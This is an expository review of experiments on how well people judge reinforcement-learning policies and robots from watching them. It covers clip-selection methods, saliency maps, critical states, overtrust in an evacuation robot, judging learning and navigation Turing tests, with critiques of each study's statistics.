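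Many viewers didn't realise how little they had learned from the ordinary clips. In pairwise responses to these clips, viewers called the choice "very easy" 28% of the time and "very hard" only 8% of the time. With the search's clips, 56% of responses were "very easy" and none were "very hard". In the ranking task with ordinary clips, 80% of viewers agreed that it was easy to tell the robot they had ranked last from the one in the middle, but only 35% said the same of the middle and top robots. With the search's clips, roughly 70% agreed for the first pair and 80% for the second.

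Du and colleagues conclude that passive watching becomes less useful as policies improve, because good policies act alike in most situations. This is plausible and agrees with the earlier calculation of how many runs it takes to tell two good policies apart. But their evidence is how easy people found the ranking, and 28 of the 40 people got it wrong.

### How the search finds its clips

Du and colleagues adapted their search from adaptive stress testing, a technique engineers have used to find failures in aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. The search begins with two copies of the simulator, one for each robot, with everything in the same position. At each step it picks an "environment action", which can change anything in the simulator except the robots. In the lobby, for example, it might send a guest to the left. Both copies carry out the same environment action, and then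 each robot moves according to its own policy. The simulators contain no further randomness, so any difference between the two runs comes from the policies.

At every step the search earns a reward for how far apart the two robots' actions are. If $a$ and $b$ are the actions, written as lists of numbers such as forward and sideways speed, the reward is

$$d_a = (a_1-b_1)^2 + (a_2-b_2)^2 + \dots$$

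If one robot chooses a velocity of (0.5, 0.5) and the other (1.0, 0), the step earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This reward isn't enough on its own, because two robots that swerve back and forth in opposite directions would earn a high reward while ending up in almost the same place, and a viewer would see little difference between them. When either robot reaches an end state, the search therefore earns a further reward proportional to the squared distance between the robots' final states. If time runs out first, the designer can supply some other measure to guide the search.

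The search chooses environment actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which treats the possible sequences of events as a branching tree. It tries many sequences from the same start and gradually makes more of its attempts on the branches that have scored best. It keeps a list of the best sequences, and the top one at the end becomes the clip. Three pairs of policies, each with two starting arrangements, required six searches.

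### Clips chosen for one policy at a time

An older approach chooses clips for each policy separately. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, presented an algorithm that picks out moments when a wrong move would be costly. It uses Q-values, which many learning programs compute anyway. $Q(s,a)$ is the program's own estimate of the reward it will go on to collect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst action,

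$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

A delivery robot coming up behind a luggage trolley might estimate 8 points for passing on the left, 7 for passing on the right and −5 for driving straight on. The importance of that moment is the highest estimate minus the lowest, which is 13. In an empty lobby, the estimates might be 8, 7 and 7, giving an importance of 1. HIGHLIGHTS runs the policy through a number of simulated games, keeps the most important moments and cuts a clip around each. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one it has kept and replaces the old one if the new one is more important. This stops the summary from filling up with near-identical scenes.

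The formula may rate moments as important when they reveal little about skill. Even a mediocre policy, for example, would avoid driving into the trolley. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the worst action can be one that no policy would consider. They also point out that a badly trained program has poor Q-values, so it may fail to identify its own important moments.

The test of HIGHLIGHTS used a version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase it. Three programs, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty viewers compared clips of the programs in pairs, without seeing the score, and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with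 clips from random moments. If a viewer would otherwise be right half the time, multiplying the odds by 2.4 raises that to about 70%, and multiplying them by 12 raises it to about 92%.

Someone who watches from the beginning until time runs out sees only the start of play. Clips of this part were especially misleading in what should have been the easiest comparison, between the weakest program and the strongest. The strongest seemed to take more risks early on, so viewers expected it to get caught. They were right about the risks, but the clips ended before they could see that it usually escaped.

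A second experiment, with 48 viewers, again found HIGHLIGHTS better than random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better still on the hardest pair, the programs with 200 and 400 games of training. Viewers often explained that the weaker program had been caught by a ghost in one of the clips. They were right, but this is weak evidence, since every program gets caught sooner or later and a clip doesn't show how often. Amir and Amir similarly recommend telling viewers how likely the scenes are, so that viewers don't give single events too much or too little weight.

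Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In the first experiment, when viewers compared the programs trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they were clearly more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random clips, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people assume a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out.

### Clips of disagreements

Separate summaries are poorly suited to comparing two good policies. The same moments may count as important for both policies, and if both act the same way in them, their summaries will look alike even if the policies behave differently everywhere else. Or the summaries may show different situations, so the viewer doesn't see what one policy would have done in the situations shown for the other.

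In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) proposed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that deals with both problems. One program, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the algorithm checks which action the second program would take, and records a disagreement if it differs from the leader's. It then lets the second program play on for a few steps, records where that leads, and returns to the point of disagreement to follow the leader again. After ten games, it has many disagreements and has to select the ones worth showing.

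It ranks them by where the two branches end up. Each program puts a value on a situation, namely its highest Q-value there, rescaled so that the two programs' numbers are comparable. The algorithm adds the two programs' values for each end point and takes the difference,

$$\mathrm{Im} = |V(s_L) - V(s_D)|,$$

where $s_L$ is the situation the leader reaches and $s_D$ the one the second program reaches. If the programs value the leader's end point at 0.7 and 0.6, and the other at 0.4 and 0.3, the importance is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. A fork whose branches soon lead back to the same place scores zero. This is why Amitai and Amir preferred the measure to one that looks only at how strongly the programs disagree about the next move. The final video contains the five highest-ranked forks, apart from near-duplicates, with both programs on the screen at once.

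The test used the game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road full of cars and then a river by jumping from log to log. An expert program averaged about 110,000 points. A second program had the same amount of training but was worse at perceiving oncoming cars, and averaged 55,000. A third had half the training and averaged 50,000. The 74 online viewers were randomly split into two groups, and everyone judged all three pairs of programs. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS video for each program. This version of HIGHLIGHTS measured importance by the gap between the best and second-best actions. The other group saw two DISAGREEMENTS videos per pair, with each program leading in one of them.

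Participants who saw the disagreement clips chose the better program more often than those who saw separate summaries. Amitai and Amir report the effects as rank-biserial correlations, which for right-or-wrong answers equal the difference between the two groups' success rates. The disagreement group's success rate was therefore about 49 percentage points higher in each of the two comparisons that involved the expert, and 24 points higher in the third. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, viewers of separate summaries were right at most about 51% of the time in the comparisons with the expert. They did no better than chance, although the expert scored twice as much as its rivals.

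Amitai and Amir hypothesize that the reason was one clip in the expert's summary, in which the frog hops back and forth between logs. Several viewers wrote that the expert looked "indecisive", and one said that its rival behaved more like a human. Amitai and Amir don't say whether the hopping served a purpose, such as waiting for a way across to open up. It may have been a flaw in a program that was otherwise much better than the others. Either way, viewers seem to have judged the whole policy by a few seconds of apparent hesitation. A delivery robot that pauses to let guests go by could lose a comparison in the same way, particularly if the clip ends before it moves on.

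If this explanation is right, it also weakens the result somewhat. The expert appeared in two of the three comparisons, presumably with the same summary both times, so one unlucky scene could account for both large differences. The answer key could be wrong for the third comparison, because Amitai and Amir averaged the scores over ten games per program, which isn't many for telling 55,000 from 50,000.

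Viewers who chose correctly were about equally confident in both groups, and the two groups were about equally satisfied with their videos, so a hotel manager who had seen only the separate summaries would have had no reason to ask for better ones.

In a second experiment, Amitai and Amir had 45 people watch programs that drove on a simulated motorway. Each program followed a different reward, and none was better than the others. Viewers had to say which of two drivers showed more of some trait, such as keeping its distance. Disagreement clips did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS in one comparison, mostly because HIGHLIGHTS had by coincidence shown a distance-keeping driver only in the lane that its rival was trained to prefer. In another comparison, the disagreement clips did somewhat worse on one question, though not significantly. Their scenes happened to show a driver whose reward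 favoured a long gap to the car ahead when its lane was clear, so it sped up and looked less considerate than it was. Either kind of summary can therefore mislead viewers through the selection of only a handful of scenes.

### Judging whether an update has helped

More recent work is scarce. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only two works under policy comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos, but in its objective test people matched a summary to the right program rather than choosing the better program. The crowd-navigation experiment doesn't seem to have a published replication.

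The largest of the newer studies, *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), deals with a slightly different choice, between a policy and its update. In it, 280 people trained a program that moved around a small grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, a person watched the program and corrected its moves. The system then picked the policy from a ready-made set that best matched all the corrections so far. After a warning that updates can make things worse, the person decided whether to keep the new policy or go back to the old one.

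A policy counted as better if it had the higher average score over 18 boards. One group compared the old and new policies on the board where they had just given their corrections, a second on a board drawn at random, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration and had to accept every update.

In the control group, 65% of updates were improvements, so a person who always said yes would be right 65% of the time, rather than 50%. How often people catch harmful updates matters more, since someone who always says yes would never catch one. People made the right choice on 42% of harmful updates with the same board as before, and on 73% with the board of greatest difference.

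Seeing the familiar board did help people choose the better policy for that board. For updates that improved the average, 90% of their choices were correct for that board, against 78% in the group that saw the greatest difference. People who saw the familiar board also gave higher ratings when asked whether the demonstration had shown them what their corrections had done. It had, but it was a poor basis for judging the other boards. The same problem could arise in a lobby if an engineer fixes a fault at the lifts and then demonstrates the new policy there.

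Solomon and colleagues report very small p-values for the main comparison, probably too small. The Mann-Whitney statistic can't exceed the product of the two group sizes, which would be 62 × 73 = 4,526 if each person counted once. They report 24,771, so the test must have treated every choice as a separate observation, although each person made several. The 31-point gap on harmful updates is large enough that it may well remain significant after a proper correction, but the strength of the evidence is hard to judge from the published tests.

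A more basic difficulty with their method of choosing boards is that the system has to score both policies on every candidate board to find the one where the scores differ most. If these boards are a fair sample, the system could simply average the scores and tell the person which policy is better.

### Can a striking difference favour the worse policy?

These selection rules don't prevent the chosen scenes from favouring one policy. Du and colleagues' search squares the differences between the robots, and the DISAGREEMENTS formula takes an absolute value, so both measures would stay the same if the two policies swapped behaviours. Both methods find scenes in which the policies differ, but which policy looks better in them depends on chance or on the character of the policies.

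Suppose that on 95% of crossings Robot A scores 2 points more than Robot B, because it is a little quicker. On the other 5% it gets stuck behind a trolley and scores 20 points less. On average A is ahead by

$$0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 20 = 0.9$$

points per crossing. A rule that picks the crossing with the largest difference in score will always pick one with the trolley, and every attentive viewer will then choose B. More clips wouldn't help, since the top five or the top fifty would all show A stuck. A hotel might still want to know about the trolley, and might even decide that its scoring was wrong. But by the measure it had stated, the chosen clips would produce a confident and unanimous mistake, where a random clip would show A ahead 95 times in 100.

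This didn't happen in the crowd-navigation study. Viewers could hardly have been right 95% of the time unless the better policy looked better in all six of the search's clips. That is encouraging, but with only six trials the true rate could be as low as 54%, as with the six perfect crossings earlier. The six searches also weren't independent, since they all involved the same three policies. These policies were snapshots of a single learner, and a later snapshot has probably kept most of what the earlier one could do. Two robots from different manufacturers are more likely to have different strengths, so the most striking scene could easily favour the worse one.

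The study of updates may contain some cases of this kind. Even when they saw the board of greatest difference, people made the wrong choice on 27% of harmful updates. They may have misread the demonstration, or the board may have favoured the policy that was worse on average. Solomon and colleagues don't separate these explanations, but they could do so by checking, for each update, which policy scored higher on the board that the person saw.

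A policy can also do better than another on one measure and worse on a second. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) asked people to compare three Pac-Man programs and used both average score and survival time as ground truth. The program with the lowest score, 944 points against 2,036 for the best, survived about nine times as long as either of the others because it had learned to avoid the ghosts. It would presumably look better in clips of the ghosts closing in, and the other two in clips of the maze filling with edible ghosts.

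An experimenter could reduce the risk by showing the most striking scene where A does better and the most striking scene where B does, with an estimate of how often such scenes occur. For the trolley, the experimenter would tell the viewer that A gets stuck once in 20 crossings. None of these experiments used this approach, though it would fit Amir and Amir's advice about likelihood.

### What it takes to choose the clips

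To choose clips, Du and colleagues' search needs a simulator that can replay the same events for two robots, and DISAGREEMENTS needs one that can return to an earlier moment. HIGHLIGHTS and DISAGREEMENTS also need the programs' Q-values, which a manufacturer may not disclose and some kinds of policy don't have. DISAGREEMENTS also assumes a short list of possible actions. Two robots that can choose any speed and direction will almost never choose exactly the same ones, so they would count as disagreeing almost all the time. Du and colleagues designed their search partly to avoid this problem, and it works without Q-values.

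What viewers learn depends on how realistic the simulated people are. The search can move the crowd in whatever way makes the two policies differ most, and its reward doesn't favour likely movements unless the designer adds a term for that. It might find that the policies differ most when three pedestrians turn round at the same moment and walk straight at the robot. Viewers would then learn which policy copes better with an event that may never happen in the lobby.

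A good simulator also makes viewers less necessary. In every experiment with a right answer, that answer was a score the computer had already calculated, so the experimenters could have ranked the policies without asking anyone. They needed the score to check the viewers. Outside an experiment, people's judgement is most useful for qualities the simulator doesn't score, such as whether guests feel crowded. We can't infer how well viewers would judge those from their 95% accuracy at recognising the higher return. For the hotel, the search may be more useful as a source of test scenes. Staff could set up the trolley in the real lobby, send both robots past it a few dozen times, and count how often each one gets stuck.

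## Experiments in which people judge one robot's competence, robustness or learning

Staff at a hotel with only one robot cannot compare it with another, but they still need to know what it can do, whether it will work after someone rearranges the lobby, and when to step in. Several experiments have asked people such questions, usually by showing them two or three robots or game programs and asking about each. The answers are harder to check than a choice between two policies, because the researcher must first decide which measurement a viewer's opinion should match.

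### Estimating what a program can do

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the choice of clips changes people's opinion of a program's abilities. They trained three agents to play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. One agent had well-tuned vision and reached level 4.6 on average. Another could see cars from far away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves, and it averaged level 2.0. The third had received a huge penalty in training for falling into the river. It could cross the road but never jumped onto the logs, so it never got past level 1.

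The analysis covered 77 online viewers, each of whom saw six of eleven kinds of video. Most kinds showed each frog in four clips of about five seconds. The researchers picked the clips by a rule, such as choosing the situations that the frog met most often or those where its own estimate of reward was lowest. One kind showed a single longer sequence in which the frog got from a bad position to a good one. The researchers hid the score, level and lives, and called the frogs "players" so that viewers would believe people were controlling them. Viewers then rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

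As ground truth, Sequeira and Gervasio used the average level reached and the average number of lives lost per game. They converted the viewers' ratings of the three frogs into shares that add up to one, did the same with the game results, and measured the gap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $p_i$ is the true share of frog $i$, $q_i$ the viewers' share and $m_i$ the average of the two, then

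$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12 \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The result is 0 if the shares match and 1 if they don't overlap. The values in between are not intuitive. For example, if the true shares for two frogs are 80% and 20% and viewers reverse them, the divergence is only 0.28.

| Clips shown | Error about advanced levels | Error about needing help |
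|---|---|---|
| Most frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Least frequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half of each | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Worst situations | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Best situations | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| One clip of each of six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from bad to good | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The two ground truths rank the frogs in the same order, so the first two rows seem to contradict each other. This is probably because the first question mostly tests whether viewers can pick out the best frog, and the second whether they can pick out the worst. Sequeira and Gervasio trace the 0.73 to the cautious frog and the one that avoids water, and the 0.92 to the cautious frog and the best one. So viewers of frequent situations apparently recognised the best frog but mistook the cautious one for the worst. Viewers of rare situations apparently recognised the worst frog but mistook the cautious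 one for the best. That would make sense if the cautious frog spends much of its time hesitating on the road and occasionally does something impressive. It also resembles the case of the expert frog that viewers called "indecisive".

Clips of the worst situations made the best frog look weaker than it was and made all three frogs seem to fail equally. Showing one clip of each kind of situation didn't help either, and the people who saw those clips were the least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused them.

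Viewers of the single sequence were the most confident, and they ordered the frogs quite well, but they did much worse at judging how far the cautious frog would get. To score judgements about one frog at a time, Sequeira and Gervasio treated the ratings and the game results as two bell curves and measured how little they overlapped, again from 0 to 1. The score for the cautious frog's level was 0.91 after the single sequence and 0.48 after clips of its worst situations. Presumably, viewers who had seen the frog get out of trouble one time expected it to do so regularly.

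Some of the other large errors come from the scoring. For two bell curves with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, the distance $H$ (the Hellinger distance) satisfies

$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right).$$

The frog that avoided water reached level 1 and lost all three lives in every game, so its $\sigma$ is zero. This makes the square root zero and $H$ equal to 1, whatever viewers believe. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the viewers from the distances of 0.98 or 0.99 that this frog received with all eleven kinds of video.

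Viewers also marked where each frog needed practice, and the answer key was the number of deaths in each part of the game. A frog that never enters the river can't die there, so saying that it should practise jumping onto logs counted as wrong. Yet this was sensible advice, and Sequeira and Gervasio describe the logs as that frog's greatest difficulty.

### A strategy that depends on something viewers overlook

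Suppose the hotel's robot finds the lifts by following a strip of tape that decorators left on the floor. It will perform perfectly until a cleaner removes the tape, and people watching a video of its successful crossings might see no sign of a problem.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) built a program with this kind of weakness. They trained two programs to imitate an expert program at Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. For one program, they added a row of pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely next move. For the other, the control, these pixels had random values, so it had to learn from the ball, paddle and bricks. After training, both played at least as well as a human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell such programs apart by watching them play.

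They then asked 31 students which of the two had the more robust strategy. The students first watched ordinary videos, and then the same videos with coloured maps of what each program's decisions depended on. To make a map, the computer blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the program again and measures how much its output changes:

$$S = \tfrac12\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2,$$

where $\pi(I)$ is the list of scores the program gives to the possible moves for the original picture, and $\pi(I')$ the list for the blurred one. Patches with a large $S$ get a strong colour.

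| Judged more robust | Video alone | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Program that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control program | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The first column corresponds to 15, 11 and 5 students. A split of 15 to 11 is what one would expect from tossing coins, and since the two programs looked nearly identical, "can't tell" was the best available answer. Only five students gave it, while the other 26 expressed an opinion that the footage couldn't support.

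With the maps, 18 students chose the control program and 8 chose the other. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so this result alone isn't strong evidence. Everyone also saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing could have contributed to the change. The maps are the more likely cause, though, because students who changed their minds generally mentioned the coloured dots at the top of the screen in their explanations. After seeing the maps, 21 of the 31 students said the flawed program mainly looked at the hint pixels, whereas 21 had named the ball before.

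Specialists can make the same mistake. After watching a strong program play Pong, Greydanus and colleagues first thought that it lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps suggested that its moves while setting up the shot depended on little except the position of its own paddle. They concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent always reacted the same way. A map can only suggest such a weakness. Changing the opponent, blanking out the hint pixels or, in the lobby, pulling up the tape tests for it directly.

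### Deciding when to take over

People who supervise a robot need to know in which situations it will fail. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing them how the robot acts in critical states, where the choice of action matters a great deal. They call a state $s$ critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \operatorname{mean}_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

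which means that the best action is worth at least $t$ more than an action picked at random. HIGHLIGHTS uses a similar rule but subtracts the value of the worst action.

Two policies were trained to steer a simulated car along a motorway. Policy A had 10,000 rounds of training and crashed about once in 700 time steps. Policy B had 3,000 rounds and crashed about once in 640. An observer would have to see roughly 2,000 crashes by each policy to tell the two rates apart reliably by counting. But B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A could handle, and a supervisor could in principle learn to recognise these situations.

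Sixty online viewers were split into three groups. One group saw how policies A and B each acted in ten of their own critical states, another saw random states, and the third watched each policy drive for a minute. All three groups then rated how likely they would be to take control from each policy in a set of new traffic situations. In the seven critical situations, only the group that had seen critical states was significantly more inclined to take over from B than from A. That group also gave A higher trust ratings than B, but the difference was not significant.

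The reported p-value for taking control is 0.001, but the degrees of freedom show that the analysis adjusted for each viewer's general caution and then treated that viewer's 14 answers as independent. Some viewers probably reacted more strongly than others to the difference between A and B, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value implies. The test also pools the seven situations, so it can't show whether viewers would have taken over where B fails or were just more wary of B everywhere.

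Viewers who saw critical states were also less likely to take control from either policy than viewers in the other groups. This may be an improvement for policy A, but it means that people became more relaxed about a car running policy B, which fails in some simple situations, even though they could tell that it was worse than policy A.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that they might miss such failures because people notice a bad move much more readily than a missing situation. The researchers put together sets of critical states for a Pong program by hand, with at most one fault per set, and divided 72 viewers among these sets and a control condition. Viewers trusted the program much less when a set showed it making a plainly wrong move. Trust ratings didn't fall significantly when a set left out an important kind of situation, even though the omission would imply that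 the program hadn't learned to treat that situation as important.

### Following a robot that has already failed

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested what people do in a building that seems to be on fire, whereas Huang and colleagues' viewers only said what they would do. According to Georgia Tech's account of the study, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each participant to a conference room. For some participants, it first went into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice. Once the participant was inside the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the robot, now lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of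 the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes before. Thirteen is a small sample, but the result implies, with 95% confidence, that at least 75% of people would follow the robot after seeing it navigate badly. Counting some smaller trials with other kinds of failure, 42 people took part. According to R&D World, 37 of them followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. If the 42 include the 26, then 11 of the other 16 followed it. In the smaller trials, some people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken, or when it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

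It's less clear what these people believed about the robot. In the main experiment it pointed to a real exit, so following it would have got them out. They may have remembered its earlier mistakes and followed anyway, because the robot was brightly lit and they had to decide quickly. The researchers suggest it had become an authority figure. Some participants may also have guessed that the smoke was part of the experiment and played along.

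The same group found nearly the opposite in virtual environments. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people found their way through a virtual maze, with the option of a robot guide. The robot's performance affected how much they trusted it. Robinette also reports a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task. The virtual and physical experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters, but someone who says on a questionnaire that they would no longer follow a robot might still follow it down a smoky corridor.

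### Judging whether a robot is learning

Engineers often watch a robot during training, and some methods have a person teach it by giving feedback. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on what people conclude about learning when they can only watch. In the first, nine people thought aloud while a program learned to cross a frozen lake without falling in. Many of their 264 statements were about what the program wanted and knew, and how it made decisions and learned. One participant said the program was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, though its rewards did not favour safety.

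In the second experiment, 34 online participants watched a simulated cleaning robot learn to collect dirt and leave a room without breaking vases, and a simulated arm learn to push a box of medicine across a table. For each robot, they saw clips from the early, middle and late parts of its training, and after each clip they estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned.

The average estimates rose over time for both robots. Early on, participants thought the cleaning robot was learning faster, and later they thought the arm was. The robots' actual learning curves, based on the rewards they collected, showed the same reversal. The rise alone is weak evidence that people can judge learning, because participants knew they were watching a robot learn and saw the clips in order, so they would probably have given increasing numbers anyway. The reversal is harder to explain that way,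 but it is based on three clips per robot. Both robots eventually succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would recognise a robot that was never going to learn the task.

*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) went back to the participants' 816 written answers about the robots' goals, knowledge, decisions and learning, and 204 about how they would teach them. It finds that people often mistook exploration for randomness or a complete lack of learning. One wrote that the robot was "not learning here at all". People also overlooked gradual improvement, and some thought the robot had its priorities wrong, for example by avoiding furniture so much that it got stuck. The paper gives quotations but no counts, so it's hard to say how common each mistake was.

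The way such a robot learns makes these mistakes understandable. The cleaning robot keeps a table with the value of every move in every position. After each move it computes an error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the reward it just received, $Q(s,a)$ the old value of the move, and $Q(s',a')$ the value of the next one. It then adds a fraction of $\delta$ to the old value. Take a fraction of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, which Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens used in a simulation, and suppose that the only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit. All values start at zero. The first time the robot gets there, only the value of its last move changes, from 0 to 0.1. On the second trip by the same route, the move before that goes from 0 to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. A move ten steps from the exit keeps its value of zero until the tenth successful trip. Someone watching the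 robot set off would see no improvement at that point for nine trips, although the table changed on every one of them.

In the simulation, the corrections were large for roughly the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rewards visibly increased. Viewers are partly right about this period, since exploration often involves random moves, but they are wrong to infer from the randomness that the robot is learning nothing. But a large correction isn't necessarily an improvement. The largest ones came when the robot hit a vase, and they stayed large there even late in training.

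The 2025 and 2026 findings, which may look inconsistent, are both what we would expect if people judge learning by visible success. The learning curves in the 2025 study measured rewards, which came mostly from things viewers could see, such as cleaning up dirt or delivering the box. Judgments based on visible success would therefore match the curves quite closely, even if viewers had no idea what was happening in the table. Those judgments would be wrong when the table was improving but the behaviour wasn't yet, which is mostly early in training. Viewers' remarks that the robot lacked knowledge likewise came mostly in the early clips of the 2025 study and had almost disappeared by the last one.

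### Errors that more footage would and wouldn't fix

Watching more runs would help a viewer who has generalised from a single good run, provided the extra clips aren't all of the same kind. More runs in an unchanged lobby wouldn't expose the robot that follows the tape, because every crossing would look equally good. Staff would have to move things around and watch again, or find out what the robot's decisions depend on.

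Equating visible success with learning does little harm if the hotel only wants to know how well a finished policy performs. But an engineer who makes this mistake can lose a good policy by stopping the training of a robot that looks hopeless but is about to improve. Training the robot for a while longer and measuring its returns again would be a better guide than how it looks now.

People who rely on a robot after seeing it fail may have observed it accurately, so the remedy has to change what they do at the time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the evacuation study's conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Robots are unlikely to work perfectly, and the robot that follows the tape would be unable to detect that it had a fault to report.

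## Tests of whether observers can tell human from machine navigation

In the experiments so far, researchers first had to decide which score would count as the right answer. A test of whether judges can tell a person from a computer program avoids that decision, because the researchers know who was at the controls and can mark every answer right or wrong. Judges watch one clip of a person steering a character to a goal in a video game and one of a program doing the same, then say which shows the person. If they can't tell the difference, they will be right about half the time.

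Tests that ask observers to tell human from machine navigation are based on Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine passes as intelligent if a questioner can't tell its conversation from a person's. According to *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025), a version of Turing's test is the most common way to assess how human a game character seems. For robot evaluation, these tests show how well people interpret movement and whether movement that looks human is also good navigation.

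### The Navigation Turing Test

For *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) recorded seven people as they ran across a game map of about 500 by 320 metres to a goal that could appear in any of 16 places. Two programs learned the same task by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching the goal quickly and staying on the map, but not for style. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as its own position and the direction and distance of the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image.

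Devlin and colleagues used sixty employees of their institution as judges. Half compared a person with the hybrid agent in six pairs of clips, and the other half compared a person with the symbolic agent. They picked the person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic one. The human players had to end the recordings by hand and stood still for a moment while doing so, which could have revealed that they were human, so the researchers removed the final one to three seconds.

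Each group also judged four pairs in which both clips showed agents. Judges called the hybrid agent more human-like 78% of the time in one group and 62% in the other. This doesn't fit well with their other answers, because an agent that looks more human should be harder to tell from a person, yet judges identified the hybrid agent slightly more often (84% against 77%). That difference only just reached significance (p = 0.046). Because everyone in a group saw the same six pairs, a few unrepresentative clips could have produced it, as in the crowd-navigation experiment.

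Because human judges are slow, Devlin and colleagues also trained six classifiers to tell human runs from agent runs. The training data were 100 human runs and 198 agent runs, labeled by source. On the clips the judges had seen, the classifiers picked out the human between 58% and 85% of the time. The two most accurate classifiers used only the character's position at each moment, not the video.

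These figures also measure agreement with the judges, but only because the majority of judges was right about all 12 pairs. A classifier that spotted agents by a cue that people never notice would have scored just as well. The pairs of agents are a better test of whether the classifiers rely on the same cues as people. On those pairs, the classifiers matched the majority between 23% and 53% of the time, which is no better than chance, though there were only eight such pairs. Devlin and colleagues advise against using the classifiers as a reward in training, since an agent could learn to exploit the classifiers' weaknesses.

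### An agent that judges took for a person

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) identified three habits that might reveal that the two agents were machines. The agents swung the camera abruptly, often ran into walls and sometimes moved oddly slowly. The researchers trained a new version of the hybrid agent with a penalty for each habit and more finely spaced turning angles. They then recruited 192 judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each judge six pairs of clips, with a person in one clip and the same agent in the other.

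| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | Median uncertainty (1 = extremely certain, 5 = extremely uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 2.17 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 1.92 |
| New | 92 | 50% | 2.17 |

An agent passes this test if the 95% interval for the judges' median accuracy includes 50%. Only the new agent passed. Having fewer judges widens the interval and makes the test easier to pass, but the new agent had nearly twice as many judges as the others. The median is imprecise, though, because each judge gave only six answers. If every answer has the same chance of being right, the median judge will get three out of six for any chance between about 42% and 58%, so the judges may have done a little better than guessing. The judges also all saw the same six pairs, and the median would probably be three if nearly all of them spotted the person in the same three pairs and chose the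 agent in the other three.

The judges explained their choices in writing, and two researchers sorted 395 of the explanations. Most mentioned smooth movement, a sense of purpose or a response to the surroundings. Judges with high and low accuracy mentioned smoothness equally often, but the accurate judges more often took it as a sign of a person, while the others more often took it as a sign of a machine. Accuracy seems to have depended partly on whether a judge's expectations of AI matched the agent being judged. Experience with video games made no measurable difference.

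One judge mistook the machine's clip for the human's because the machine took the obvious route and the human took the longest one possible. The judge wrote, "A human generally would take the easiest route." This would have been a sensible answer to a question about which of the two navigated better.

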